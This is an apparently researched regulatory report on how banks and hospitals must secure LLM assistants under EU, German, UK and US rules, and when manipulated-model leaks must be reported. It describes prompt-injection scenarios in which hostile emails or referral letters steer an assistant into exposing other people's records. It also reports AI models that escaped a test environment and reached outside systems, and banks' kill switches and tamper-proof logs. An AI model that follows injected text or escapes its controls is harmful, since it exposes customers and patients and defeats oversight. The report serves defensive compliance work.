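The direct tests of the tools are probably the most valuable item because they can show that the lookup tool blocks access to other customers' accounts whatever input the model sends. The bank can explain that result to a judge in a sentence. An attack test on the model can only show that certain attacks failed.

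The bank will need its supplier's help with some of this, particularly notice of model changes. The supplier has its own duty under Article 32, and the GDPR requires it to give the bank, as controller, the information needed to show that the supplier is meeting its obligations as a processor.

General certificates are weaker evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known international standard for managing AI, but according to Nannini and colleagues it covers risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risk to people outside it. ISO/IEC 27090 does discuss prompt injection, but it offers guidance with no testable requirements. Both can help the bank organise its work, but neither would show that one customer's email can't give access to another customer's account.

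### When the bank should not deploy

Sometimes an assistant's security will not be appropriate however thoroughly the bank documents it. The clearest case is a task for which the model needs broad access while it reads outsiders' text. For example, an assistant that must search all customers' accounts to investigate a complaint can't use a lookup tool limited to one account. If a prompt injection in a single email could expose every customer's data, and the bank has no other dependable way to stop the data from leaving, it should give the search to staff or keep the outsider's text away from the model that does it.

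The bank also shouldn't use a model as the final check on identity, access or payment. With Meta's support assistant, a polite request was enough to take over an account. A model can help staff by flagging suspicious emails, but ordinary software or a person should decide whether to unlock an account.

Under the GDPR, if the bank's impact assessment shows that a high risk to people would remain despite its measures, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks in complex cases. It can also ban the processing, so a bank that expects the authority to object has good reason to change the design first.

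From December 2027, a bank also shouldn't put a new credit-scoring agent into service if it can't tell whether the agent's behaviour has changed since the assessment, and a vendor shouldn't sell an agent that it knows is still open to a working attack.

Few of these cases require the bank to abandon the whole project. It could launch the version that answers general questions, add record access once the lookup tool has passed its direct tests, and leave refunds with staff until it has enough evidence to justify automating them. Each step would need its own risk assessment, because an assessment for answering questions about opening hours doesn't cover the risks of giving the system access to accounts.

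## What do financial supervisors expect?

Financial supervisors mostly expect a bank to manage a language model like its other software. In the EU, DORA's rules on inventories, testing, logs, recovery and suppliers bind the bank even though they never mention language models. Supervisors have published a lot about AI since 2024, but nearly all of it is advice, and much of it is about criminals using AI to attack banks rather than attacks on a bank's own AI assistant.

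### How DORA reaches a language model

BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), guidance from Germany's financial supervisor on ICT risks from AI, gives the most detailed explanation. It starts from the AI Act, which defines an AI system as machine-based. A machine-based system consists of hardware and software, so it falls under DORA's broad definition of a network and information system. BaFin treats the model as a software asset. The bank's assistant is therefore a collection of ICT assets, including the model, the mailbox connection, the lookup tool and the refund tool.

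The bank must list and classify all of these. That can be difficult, because a bank can start using a model without anyone starting an AI project. BaFin warns that an ordinary program can become an AI system when it calls an outside model, and that standard office software may call one without the user knowing. A bank that lists only the systems its staff describe as AI will probably miss some.

DORA's technical standards also require tests that match the importance of the business process and show that the system suits its purpose. This is harder for a language model than for a program that does one thing. A tester can examine the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, or ask test questions and have a person or another model grade the answers. A bank that rents a hosted model may only be able to grade answers. If another model grades them, staff should check some results by hand,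 because text that manipulates the model being tested might also manipulate the grader.

BaFin recommends logging an AI system's relevant output and its calls to other software, and protecting the logs from tampering. For more important systems, it recommends a complete record of the AI's decisions and model versions, as far as data protection law allows. A bank that doesn't record the version may investigate a wrong refund from three months ago by testing a different model from the one that issued it.

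The bank must also plan for failures and test its plans at least once a year. If the hosted model fails, only the supplier can restore it, so the bank needs either staff who can answer the emails or a second model. A second model needs its own attack tests before the bank relies on it, because models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection.

DORA's proportionality principle allows lighter controls for less important systems. BaFin's example of a lower-risk system is a self-service assistant that people fully supervise and that plays no part in decisions. The bank's assistant pays refunds without approval, so the bank couldn't rely on that example.

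### BaFin's case study of an assistant

BaFin works through an invented financial firm that wants an LLM-based assistant to help its staff write texts, emails and presentations. The firm's staff can check a draft before they use it, whereas the bank's assistant sends replies and pays refunds by itself. The bank should therefore treat the suggested measures as a starting point. They follow the life of the system:

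- Data: the assistant might process data that nobody has cleared for it. The firm can sort its data by confidentiality, limit retrieval according to each user's role, and replace sensitive details with placeholders.
- Training and retrieval: an attacker might plant false material in the training data or in the documents that the assistant retrieves. The firm can check both beforehand.
- Deployment: a careless set-up might let attackers into internal systems. The firm can isolate the assistant, require a second identity check at login, and ask the owner of the data to approve each connection.
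- Operation: an attacker might use prompt injection, or reach other systems through the model's connections. A faulty assistant might also show confidential information to staff who have no right to see it.
- Maintenance: outdated software might contain known flaws. The firm can automate security updates, write an incident plan for the assistant, and simulate attacks to measure how fast staff respond.
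- Retirement: old data might leak after the firm stops using the assistant. The firm can delete stored conversations and block the accounts of former employees.

Checking documents beforehand would work for the bank's refund policy, but not for payment references, which strangers write every day. The measures BaFin lists directly under prompt injection also fit the bank's assistant poorly. They are tools that explain the model's answers, security training for staff, and research into which prompts cause which effects, followed by suitable restrictions. Training can't help when no employee sees the email, and researchers can't test every wording an attacker might use.

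The more useful measures appear a few lines later, as protection against attackers who reach other systems through the model. They include narrow access rights, isolation of the model, human review of security-critical output, and limits on using LLMs in systems that support critical or important functions. They all reduce the harm even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

The case study then compares three places to run the model. Running it on the firm's own hardware keeps data inside the firm, but the firm needs enough skilled staff to maintain the software and can't quickly add capacity. In the firm's own section of a cloud, the main risk is dependence on the company that operates the model, unless the firm runs an open one. If the model sits outside that section, as a supplier's hosted model usually does, the main risk is that data flow to the supplier.

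The bank's assistant is in this last position. BaFin suggests contract terms, limits on uploads, a filter that looks for confidential input, and possibly giving the assistant only less sensitive data. This last measure would exclude account records, which the assistant needs for most of its work. Moving to an open model in the bank's own section of the cloud would keep the records from the supplier but could leave the assistant more exposed to prompt injection, and the case study doesn't establish which risk is worse.

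### What the July 2026 statement adds

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, published a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, on 31 July 2026. It is mainly about attackers who use the most advanced models to find and exploit software flaws faster, and it doesn't mention prompt injection.

Two points do apply to a firm's own AI. The firm should include AI components in its inventory of IT assets and keep the inventory continuously up to date. It should also review its risk appetite framework, the document that sets how much risk it will accept, to cover both its own use of advanced models and its indirect exposure to them. For the bank's assistant, useful limits might be the most it can refund in a day, the most accounts it can open in an hour, and the attack success rate in testing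 above which the bank will switch off the refund tool.

Several of the defences the ESAs suggest against attackers' AI would also help if someone manipulated the assistant, including least privilege, access that lasts only as long as a task needs it, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. The ESAs present these as illustrations and state that the annex listing them adds no requirements.

### What the contract with a model supplier must cover

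DORA binds most model suppliers only indirectly, through the terms it requires in their contracts with banks. It requires more terms when the service supports a critical or important function. The table covers the terms that cause the most difficulty with models.

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for a critical or important function | Difficulty with a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The supplier cooperates with the bank's supervisors | The bank and its supervisors can inspect and audit without restriction | An audit can't show how the model will react to an attack nobody has tried |
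| Incidents | The supplier helps, free or at a price fixed beforehand | The supplier reports developments that could materially affect the service | A supplier that keeps no prompts has less evidence to share |
| Subcontracting | The contract gives the locations where subcontractors provide services and process data | The contract states whether the supplier may subcontract, and on what conditions | The model may run on another company's cloud |
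| Leaving | The bank can end the contract and get its data back in a usable form | The supplier continues the service during a transition period | The bank usually can't take the model with it |

Contract terms on incidents can conflict with data protection. A bank may ask its supplier to delete prompts immediately so that thieves can't steal them, but then the supplier can't help reconstruct what an attacker's email contained. The bank could resolve this by keeping the full logs itself and protecting them well.

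Subcontracting can be hard to trace because a request may pass through an intermediary, a model host and a cloud company. BaFin expects a bank to know at all times who helps process its data for important functions, and where. BaFin also considers it useful to extend audit rights to subcontractors, so that the bank can see relevant AI logs and security measures. Novita's misrouted requests showed that the bank also needs to check where the data actually go.

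To prepare for leaving a supplier, BaFin recommends that a bank agree on export formats for its models, training data and settings before signing the contract, and store copies independently of the supplier. A bank that rents a closed model can export its instructions, tool definitions and test emails, but not the model. A replacement may respond differently to the same email, so a realistic exit plan includes time to repeat the attack tests, and perhaps a period in which staff approve every refund.

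Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA*, a briefing from a law firm that acts for technology suppliers, predicts that banks will ask model suppliers increasingly detailed questions about failure modes, incident reporting and dependence on cloud companies. It also advises suppliers to make sure banks apply DORA proportionately, so suppliers may resist a bank that demands every possible right for a minor service. But the bank can't give up the required terms to get a deal. If a supplier refuses audit rights, the bank can't lawfully use that supplier's model for a critical or important function. The supplier's liability for breaking the contract is a separate matter and is usually capped.

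### Silent updates and dependence on a few suppliers

Unannounced changes to a supplier's model make it hard to meet DORA's requirement to test changes first, and BaFin calls them a particular challenge for testing. BaFin also recommends that a bank consider such changes in its risk assessment before signing a contract, even if the supplier makes all of them.

If the supplier replaces the model overnight, the assistant will still answer emails and pay refunds the next day, but the bank will have tested only the old model against attacks. The contract could prevent this by fixing the model version for a set period and requiring enough notice of a change for the bank to repeat its tests. The bank could also send the assistant the same few hundred test emails every morning and investigate if the answers change. This would catch large changes, but a new model could give the same answers and still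 be easier to manipulate.

Some updates fix security flaws, so refusing all of them is unsafe too. The ESAs encourage firms to automate urgent patches for high-risk systems, with clear rules on which patches qualify, enough testing, and a way to undo them. The bank could do this for the software around the assistant's model and treat a new model as a separate change that needs full testing. Limits enforced outside the model would still hold if an update arrived without notice.

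DORA also requires a bank to consider whether a contract for an important function would make it too dependent on one supplier or a few connected ones. BaFin suggests using models from several suppliers, but notes that this means more work. Those suppliers may also be less independent than the bank expects, since two model developers can rent computers from the same cloud company. If many banks use the same model, an attack that works against one bank's assistant may also work against others.

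The ESAs directly oversee suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector. There were nineteen in 2025, according to PwC Legal (2026). The list from November 2025 includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all host language models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The ESAs have asked the relevant critical suppliers how they manage the new risks from advanced AI, and expect to cover those risks in their 2027 examinations. This oversight may give a bank some reassurance about the company hosting its model, but not about how the model responds to a hostile email.

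### New York's letters

New York's Part 500 already requires financial firms to assess their cyber risks, limit access to information and oversee suppliers. The state's Department of Financial Services has published letters on how AI affects these duties, covering both attackers' use of AI and firms' own.

In its October 2024 letter, *Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence and Strategies to Combat Related Risks*, the department warns that criminals can use AI to imitate people convincingly, including in faked audio and video, and to carry out technical attacks faster. It also warns that a firm's own AI may hold large amounts of confidential data and depend on vulnerable suppliers. For the risks from firms' own AI, the department advises them to consider watching for unusual queries that could be attempts to extract confidential information, and blocking staff queries that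 would expose such information to a public AI tool. It also recommends training the relevant staff to defend AI systems.

On 21 May 2026 the department issued two more letters, one an advisory on the most advanced AI models and the other about periods of heightened threat from any cause. Both mainly concern attackers, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*. The advisory recommends fixing software flaws faster, working with important suppliers and monitoring for suspicious activity. Its clearest advice about a firm's own AI is to test AI-written code, with human oversight, before using it in live systems.

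The older letter therefore has more relevant advice for a New York bank with a refund assistant, though neither letter describes how to contain a manipulated agent. Part 500 requires the bank to update its risk assessment when new technology materially changes its cyber risk. Giving a model access to customer accounts would very likely count as such a change.

### FINRA on access the system already has

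The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, addresses prompt injection more directly. Its *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* explains that traditional cybersecurity tries to prevent unauthorised access, whereas prompt injection misuses a system "that already has legitimate access", which is known as the confused deputy problem.

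Many familiar security alerts may not be triggered by an attack that manipulates an AI assistant. If a brokerage's assistant can look up client accounts and instructions hidden in an email make it look up the wrong one, there is no failed login, stolen password or malicious software to detect. The access log records an authorised system performing a permitted action. To notice the attack, the firm has to compare each lookup with the client request that should have prompted it.

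FINRA also explains how the problem varies with firm size. Small firms usually buy ready-made tools and rely on the vendor's security, midsize firms connect AI to sensitive data in several departments, and large firms may connect it to customer databases and trading systems. A small firm may be unable to test the vendor's model thoroughly, but it can ask which of its own systems the tool can reach and disconnect any the tool doesn't need.

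### Federal guidance on model risk

US banks have long followed federal guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a model. The 2011 version covered methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. Banks were expected to have each model independently validated and to monitor its results. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version with guidance that excludes generative AI and agents.

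A US bank therefore can't cite this guidance as the federal standard for its assistant. The exclusion doesn't exempt the assistant from other rules, including federal standards that require banks to protect customer information. The guidance also still covers any conventional credit-scoring model that an agent calls. A bank could sensibly borrow the established methods, especially independent testing and monitoring after launch, but annual validation would be far too infrequent for a hosted model that can change overnight.

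### The Financial Stability Board and the United Kingdom

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, opened a consultation on 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets out four practices on governance of the whole organisation, six on individual uses of AI, and two on cyber risk and suppliers. On cyber risk, the draft recommends including AI scenarios in a firm's tests and exercises. For example, a bank could rehearse its response to an AI assistant sending account records to strangers, starting before the scale of the leak is known.

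The FSB published the final version on 15 October, with stronger advice on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The bank's payment system could, for example, require approval for any refund above €50 and any second refund to the same customer within a month.

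The board also dropped a line from the draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The bank should therefore reassess the assistant whenever it adds a tool, even if the model stays the same.

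In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury have issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. According to Esposito (2026), in *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills*, they warn that AI lets attackers work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale, and they reinforce existing resilience expectations. The UK's operational resilience rules already require banks to identify their important business services and set the longest tolerable disruption to each. If a UK bank's assistant handled most payment disputes, the bank would have to be able to switch it off and still resolve disputes within that limit.

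### Which expectations bind

Non-binding guidance can still affect a bank, because supervisors may ask why the bank ignored a known risk. In *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*, the law firm Jones Day expects supervisors to use the German guidance as a benchmark in practice, although BaFin wrote that the guidance sets no supervisory expectations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's Department of Financial Services often follows its guidance with targeted enforcement.

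| Rule or document | Does it bind? | Likely effect on a bank's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and its technical standards | Yes, for EU financial firms | Supervisors can require the bank to fix missing controls or contract terms |
| Part 500 | Yes, for firms that New York licenses | The department can penalise an outdated risk assessment |
| UK operational resilience rules | Yes, for the UK firms they cover | The bank must be able to cope without the assistant |
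| BaFin's guidance | No | German supervisors may compare the bank's controls with it |
| ESAs' statement | No | National supervisors may adjust what they ask for |
| New York's letters | No | Examiners may ask how the firm considered them |
| FINRA's explanation | No | A brokerage would struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable |
| Federal model-risk guidance | No, and it excludes generative AI and agents | The bank has to choose and justify its own methods |
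| FSB's practices | No | National authorities may draw on them in later rules |

A bank can therefore depart from the advice if it has a good reason and can show that its own controls work. For example, an EU bank could skip explainability tools and spend the money on a lookup tool that can access only one account. It couldn't leave the assistant out of its inventory on the same grounds, because the law requires the inventory.

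### What banks do with their own agents

Large US banks already use agents in payments, wealth management and other work. Some are now restricting them, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which relies mainly on anonymous banking and industry sources. Banks began reviewing their controls after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. No bank had suffered a similar incident by the time of the report.

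According to the full account in Hindustan Times, the measures include:

- Restricted credentials: banks limit which systems an agent can enter and what it may do there, and are studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's login.
- Time and work limits: banks restrict how long an agent can keep running and how much it can do, which also limits the cost of a mistake.
- Separated logs: banks keep activity records and passwords out of the agent's reach, so that it can't alter the evidence of its actions.
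- Shutdown plans: banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it started, and are testing backup arrangements for work such as loan processing and fraud detection.

Four sources described the access limits and kill switches, but only one described the time limits and backup tests. Three said that some access controls existed before the incident and that banks had since tested, strengthened or extended them. The report gives no figures on how many banks have adopted each measure or how well it works. Banks are also blocking agents that belong to customers or outside companies, which raises different questions about who authorised a payment.

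These measures respond to agents that got out of control without an attacker's email, but most would also contain prompt injection. A restricted credential protects other accounts whether the agent misbehaves because of a stranger's text or its own error. For the bank's assistant, limiting how many accounts it can access would help more than limiting how long it can run, since one injected email could cause a leak within seconds.

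One source told Reuters that banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions and limits. The FSB had dropped almost the same comparison a month earlier. The comparison works reasonably well for access, because an agent, like a new clerk, should have its own login and only the permissions it needs, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. A clerk who has handled refunds sensibly for a year will probably continue to do so, while an agent with the same record can fail on the next email if an attacker words it the right way. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former federal bank regulator quoted in the Reuters report, similarly says that agents can behave after launch in ways that testing did not reveal.

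A kill switch is useful only if the bank can manage without the agent. If the agent answers 3,000 emails a day and the remaining staff can answer 400, a manager who suspects an attack will hesitate to switch it off. The bank could instead let staff disable only the refund and lookup tools, so that the agent can still answer general questions while they investigate.

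## What must health care providers do?

US health care providers must protect patient data in a language model as they would in any other software. Their main duties come from the HIPAA Security Rule, which dates from 2003 and last changed in 2013. It binds "covered entities", such as hospitals and health insurers, and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule through its Office for Civil Rights. In April 2026 the office's director said that the rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026), a report by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

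The rule (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*) lets a provider choose any security measures that are reasonable and appropriate. The provider must consider its size, its technical capabilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. As under the GDPR, a weakness that nobody can fully fix doesn't rule out using a model. But the provider must protect patient data against "reasonably anticipated" threats, and prompt injection is now clearly one of them.

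Some of the rule's detailed measures are "required" and others are "addressable". A provider must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate. If it isn't, the provider must document why and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable.

### A hospital assistant that drafts replies

In another invented example, patients message a hospital through its website. For each message, an assistant fetches the patient's medication list, recent test results and notes, and a hosted model drafts a reply. A nurse checks and edits the draft, then sends it. The assistant can't send messages or change prescriptions, so it is safer than the bank's refund assistant. But it reads text written by outsiders, including patients' messages, their attachments and letters from other clinics.

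Providers must first conduct an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of patient data. In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to revise the rule, HHS says it expects the analysis for an AI tool to consider the type and amount of patient data the tool accesses, who receives those data and who receives the output. The hospital should therefore consider at least three events: a draft that includes another patient's results, a referral letter with hidden text that changes the advice, and a failure of the hosted model. It should repeat the analysis when the model changes.

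The hospital also has to reduce the risks it finds. The Office for Civil Rights has been pursuing providers that never completed a proper risk analysis, and Morgan Lewis reports that the office will also pursue providers without a detailed plan for managing the risks.

The rule allows access only to "persons or software programs" with access rights, wording that fits an assistant well. The hospital should give the assistant its own account, limited to the record of the patient whose message the assistant is answering. If the assistant used the nurse's login, an injected instruction could expose every record the nurse can open.

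The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. The Military Health System's *Access Controls* (2022), guidance for US military health care, says systems should link users to their own actions and to actions taken on their behalf. The log should therefore show that the assistant opened the record and which message or nurse prompted it to do so.

The hospital must record activity in systems that hold patient data and regularly review the records, but the rule doesn't specify what to log. Like the bank, the hospital should keep the model's full input and output and the model version, along with the nurse's final text. If the drafts and final texts are almost always identical, the drafts may be excellent or the nurses may have stopped reading them. The hospital could find out which by planting errors in a few drafts, like the bank's fake refunds, as long as the software keeps the errors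 from reaching patients.

Finally, the hospital must protect patient data from improper alteration. A reply may become part of the patient's record, where the assistant can retrieve it later. If a nurse misses a wrong dose in an AI draft in March, the error could reappear in another draft in June. The hospital can reduce this risk by labelling replies that began as AI drafts and letting the assistant take doses only from the medication list.

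### The agreement with the model supplier

A hospital may let a contractor handle patient data only under a written contract called a business associate agreement. Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016) quotes HHS's principle that a cloud company is a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic patient data for a covered entity. This applies even if the data are encrypted and the company has no key, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services*. A model supplier more clearly qualifies, because its model has to process the message to answer it. A supplier that promises to delete prompts immediately still needs an agreement, because it receives them.

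The agreement must require the supplier to follow the Security Rule, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and report any security incident it becomes aware of. Under the rule, attempted unauthorised access is an incident, so a failed prompt injection aimed at another patient's record probably qualifies. Reporting every failed attempt immediately would be of little use, and HHS notes that a large organisation may face more than 1,000 incidents an hour. The parties can agree on the timing, as long as they meet HIPAA's separate deadline for reporting breaches. For example, the supplier could send a monthly count of failed attempts and report successful ones immediately.

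Morgan Lewis suggests adding limits on the use of patient data to train models, and a right to audit the supplier, to the agreement with the supplier. If a hospital buys an AI assistant from the company that runs its records system, it needs an agreement only with that company, which needs its own with the model supplier. The hospital's risk analysis should still cover the data's whole path to the model.

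### The breach blamed on an AI agent

In an often-repeated story, an AI agent caused a breach affecting 483,000 patients. In *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, an article for bankers, Damle (2025) writes that a health technology firm's semi-autonomous agent "pushed confidential data into unsecured workflows" while trying to streamline operations. Damle doesn't name the firm or give a source.

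The number matches a breach at Serviceaide, which provides IT support services to Catholic Health, a hospital network in western New York. HIPAA Journal puts the total at 483,126 patients. Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), a letter to patients, gives a simpler account that doesn't mention AI. It says information in a database was "inadvertently made publicly available" between 19 September and 5 November 2024. The database ran on Elasticsearch, a common search program, and HIPAA Journal reports that it required no login. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out.

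The confusion may arise because Serviceaide sells AI agents, so a reader could easily conclude that one caused the breach. BeyondMachines' *Serviceaide Agentic AI company leaks data of 483,000 Catholic Health patients* puts "Agentic AI" in its headline but gives a misconfigured database as the cause. AI Incident Database's *SERVICEAIDE, INC Notice of Data Security Event May 5, 2025* (2025) reproduces the company's public notice, which doesn't mention AI, under an incident title that implicates the company's "AI Platform".

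The record therefore indicates that a database at a supplier was exposed, but it doesn't support Damle's account of the cause. Serviceaide didn't explain who or what made the database public. An automated tool could have done it, but there is no evidence that one did.

Limits on an agent's autonomy don't protect a database that anyone can open. The drafting assistant may also need a searchable copy of patient records and a store of logs, and a supplier could expose either one in the same way. The hospital should find out where both are kept and have someone test whether an outsider can reach them.

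### The proposed revision is not final

In January 2025 HHS published its proposal to make the Security Rule stricter. It would largely end the distinction between required and addressable measures and add several explicit duties.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal | Effect on the drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No explicit duty | A written list of technology assets, including AI that handles patient data | The hospital lists the assistant and reviews it in the risk analysis |
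| Encryption | Addressable | Mandatory for stored and transmitted data, with limited exceptions | Stolen copies of prompts and logs are harder to read |
| Login | Staff must prove their identity, by any suitable method | Multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions | A stolen password is less useful |
| Testing | Periodic evaluation | A penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) every year and a scan for known flaws every six months | The model may change several times between tests |
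| Suppliers | Written assurances | Written verification of technical safeguards, and notice within 24 hours when a supplier activates its emergency plan | The hospital learns of a serious failure sooner, though not necessarily its cause |

Encryption and stronger logins address the more common attacks, but they wouldn't stop a model from following hidden text in a referral letter. According to National Law Review, providers and their contractors had reported 338 large breaches in 2026 by early September and classed 313 of them as hacking or IT incidents. That category is too broad to show how many involved a model.

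HHS has not finalised the Security Rule revision, although some accounts treat it as already in force. The confusion has probably grown since 19 November 2026, when HHS published a different final rule changing the HIPAA Privacy Rule. Among other changes, that rule gives hospitals 15 days instead of 30 to answer patients' requests for their records. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) notes that some people have described it as a "security" update, although it leaves the Security Rule unchanged.

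HHS had planned to finalise the Security Rule changes in May 2026. It then moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which expects only some of the proposals to survive. The department's autumn agenda kept that date (National Law Review, *Focus on Access to PHI*, 2026). Such dates often slip, and the proposal would give providers about six months to comply, so hospitals are unlikely to face the new duties before 2028. The inventory is still worth making now, because a hospital can't analyse the risks of models it hasn't identified.

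### When the assistant becomes a medical device

The drafting assistant may also be a medical device, depending mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If it is, device rules add duties, mostly for the manufacturer.

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. It excludes administrative software, so an assistant that only answers questions about appointments isn't a device. It also excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. A tool that suggests a reply to the nurse and shows the record entries and guidelines behind it could qualify. The exclusion wouldn't cover a version that assessed photographs of rashes or sent treatment advice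 straight to patients.

Since March 2023, section 524B of the Act has set cybersecurity requirements for devices that can connect to the internet. A manufacturer seeking authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also have processes that keep the device reasonably secure, including updates, and provide a list of the device's software components. The list could name the language model, but it wouldn't show how the model responds to injected text. A significant change to the model may need a new authorisation unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance, so unannounced updates by the model's supplier are a serious problem for a device maker.

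The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines devices by their intended purpose, but it has no equivalent exclusion for software that advises professionals. In *Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled under the previous law that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. An assistant that warns the nurse about an interaction could therefore be a device in the EU but not in the United States.

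In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval as a medical device from an independent certification body. The manufacturer must follow the state of the art in information security and specify the protections that the hospital's own network needs. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to these devices. The AI Act classifies AI devices that need independent certification as high-risk, so Article 15's requirement to resist manipulation would apply to new ones from August 2028. Under certain conditions, a hospital that builds a device for its own use is exempt from much of the medical device regulation, but it must still meet the safety and security requirements.

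### Wrong answers and downtime can injure patients

A hospital can't limit the harm from a wrong answer the way a bank can cap its refunds and repay a customer who loses money. If an attacker alters a single draft reply so that it tells a patient to take a blood thinner twice a day instead of once, the patient could suffer serious bleeding. The hospital could use ordinary code to compare every drug and dose in a draft with the patient's medication list and block the draft if any don't match. This check would also catch errors that no attacker caused.

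Such a check can't catch harmful reassurance, because a draft that tells someone with signs of a stroke to wait for their next appointment contains no dose to compare. The hospital should have a clinician check the original messages for urgent symptoms and write replies on the riskiest subjects without a draft.

Downtime can also harm patients. If the hospital has reduced nursing hours because it uses a drafting assistant, an outage could leave urgent messages unread. The Security Rule already requires a plan for continuing critical work in an emergency, so the hospital needs enough staff on call to answer messages by hand.

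A hospital that suspects an attack can't lock a patient's record as safely as a bank can freeze an account, because the lock may keep an emergency doctor from seeing a dangerous allergy. The Security Rule therefore requires a procedure for obtaining patient data in an emergency. If the assistant has its own account, the hospital can cut off its access immediately without affecting the doctors' access.

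## When must a manipulated model be reported as an incident?

A bank whose assistant sends customers' records to an attacker will usually have to report it, even though nobody broke in. Some incident rules are based on whether data reached someone with no right to them, and a manipulated assistant easily meets that test. Others depend on how much harm the event did. Rules based on unauthorised access are harder to apply because prompt injection, as FINRA warned US brokerages, misuses access the assistant already has.

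### Access, disclosure or effect

| Reportable event | What the definition turns on | Does a leak through a manipulated assistant qualify? | First report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR personal data breach | Unauthorised disclosure or access, or loss or alteration of data | Yes, through disclosure | 72 hours after awareness |
| DORA major incident | Effect on critical services, plus either malicious unauthorised access or two other thresholds | Yes, if the effects are large enough | 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of awareness |
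| NIS2 significant incident | Actual or possible effect: severe disruption or loss for the operator, or considerable damage to others | Yes, if the damage is serious | 24 hours after awareness |
| HIPAA breach | Access, use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit | Yes, through disclosure | 60 days after discovery if it affects 500 or more people, otherwise after the end of the year |
| New York cybersecurity incident | Unauthorised access, disruption or misuse, with serious consequences | Yes, through misuse, if the consequences are serious | 72 hours after the firm determines that it occurred |

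The GDPR test is the simplest to apply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, repeats the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach in a summary for organisations (EDPB, 2025). The definition covers accidental disclosure and doesn't require an attacker. One example in the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) is a bank customer who receives somebody else's monthly statement. A bank would struggle to argue that security never failed because its assistant stayed within its permissions, since the GDPR requires security that protects data from unauthorised disclosure and the recipient had no right to the records.

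The question is harder to answer under DORA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a major incident as one that affects critical services and either involves "successful, malicious and unauthorised access" that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two other thresholds. These thresholds cover clients and transactions, reputation, duration, spread across countries, data losses and cost.

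It is unclear whether an injected email counts as unauthorised access. The attacker obtained records they had no right to open, and the regulation doesn't specify how access must happen. But its recitals describe intrusions, and DORA's definition of a cyber-attack lists unauthorised access and unauthorised use of an asset separately. Manipulating the assistant looks more like unauthorised use. A bank can often avoid the question, because disclosure to an unauthorised party counts towards the data-loss threshold, and only one more threshold must then be met.

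New York's Part 500 has no such gap, because it covers attempts to "misuse" a system as well as to gain access to it. A misuse becomes a reportable incident if, for example, the firm must notify another government body about it. A New York bank that must report a leak to the state attorney general would therefore also have to report it to the Department of Financial Services.

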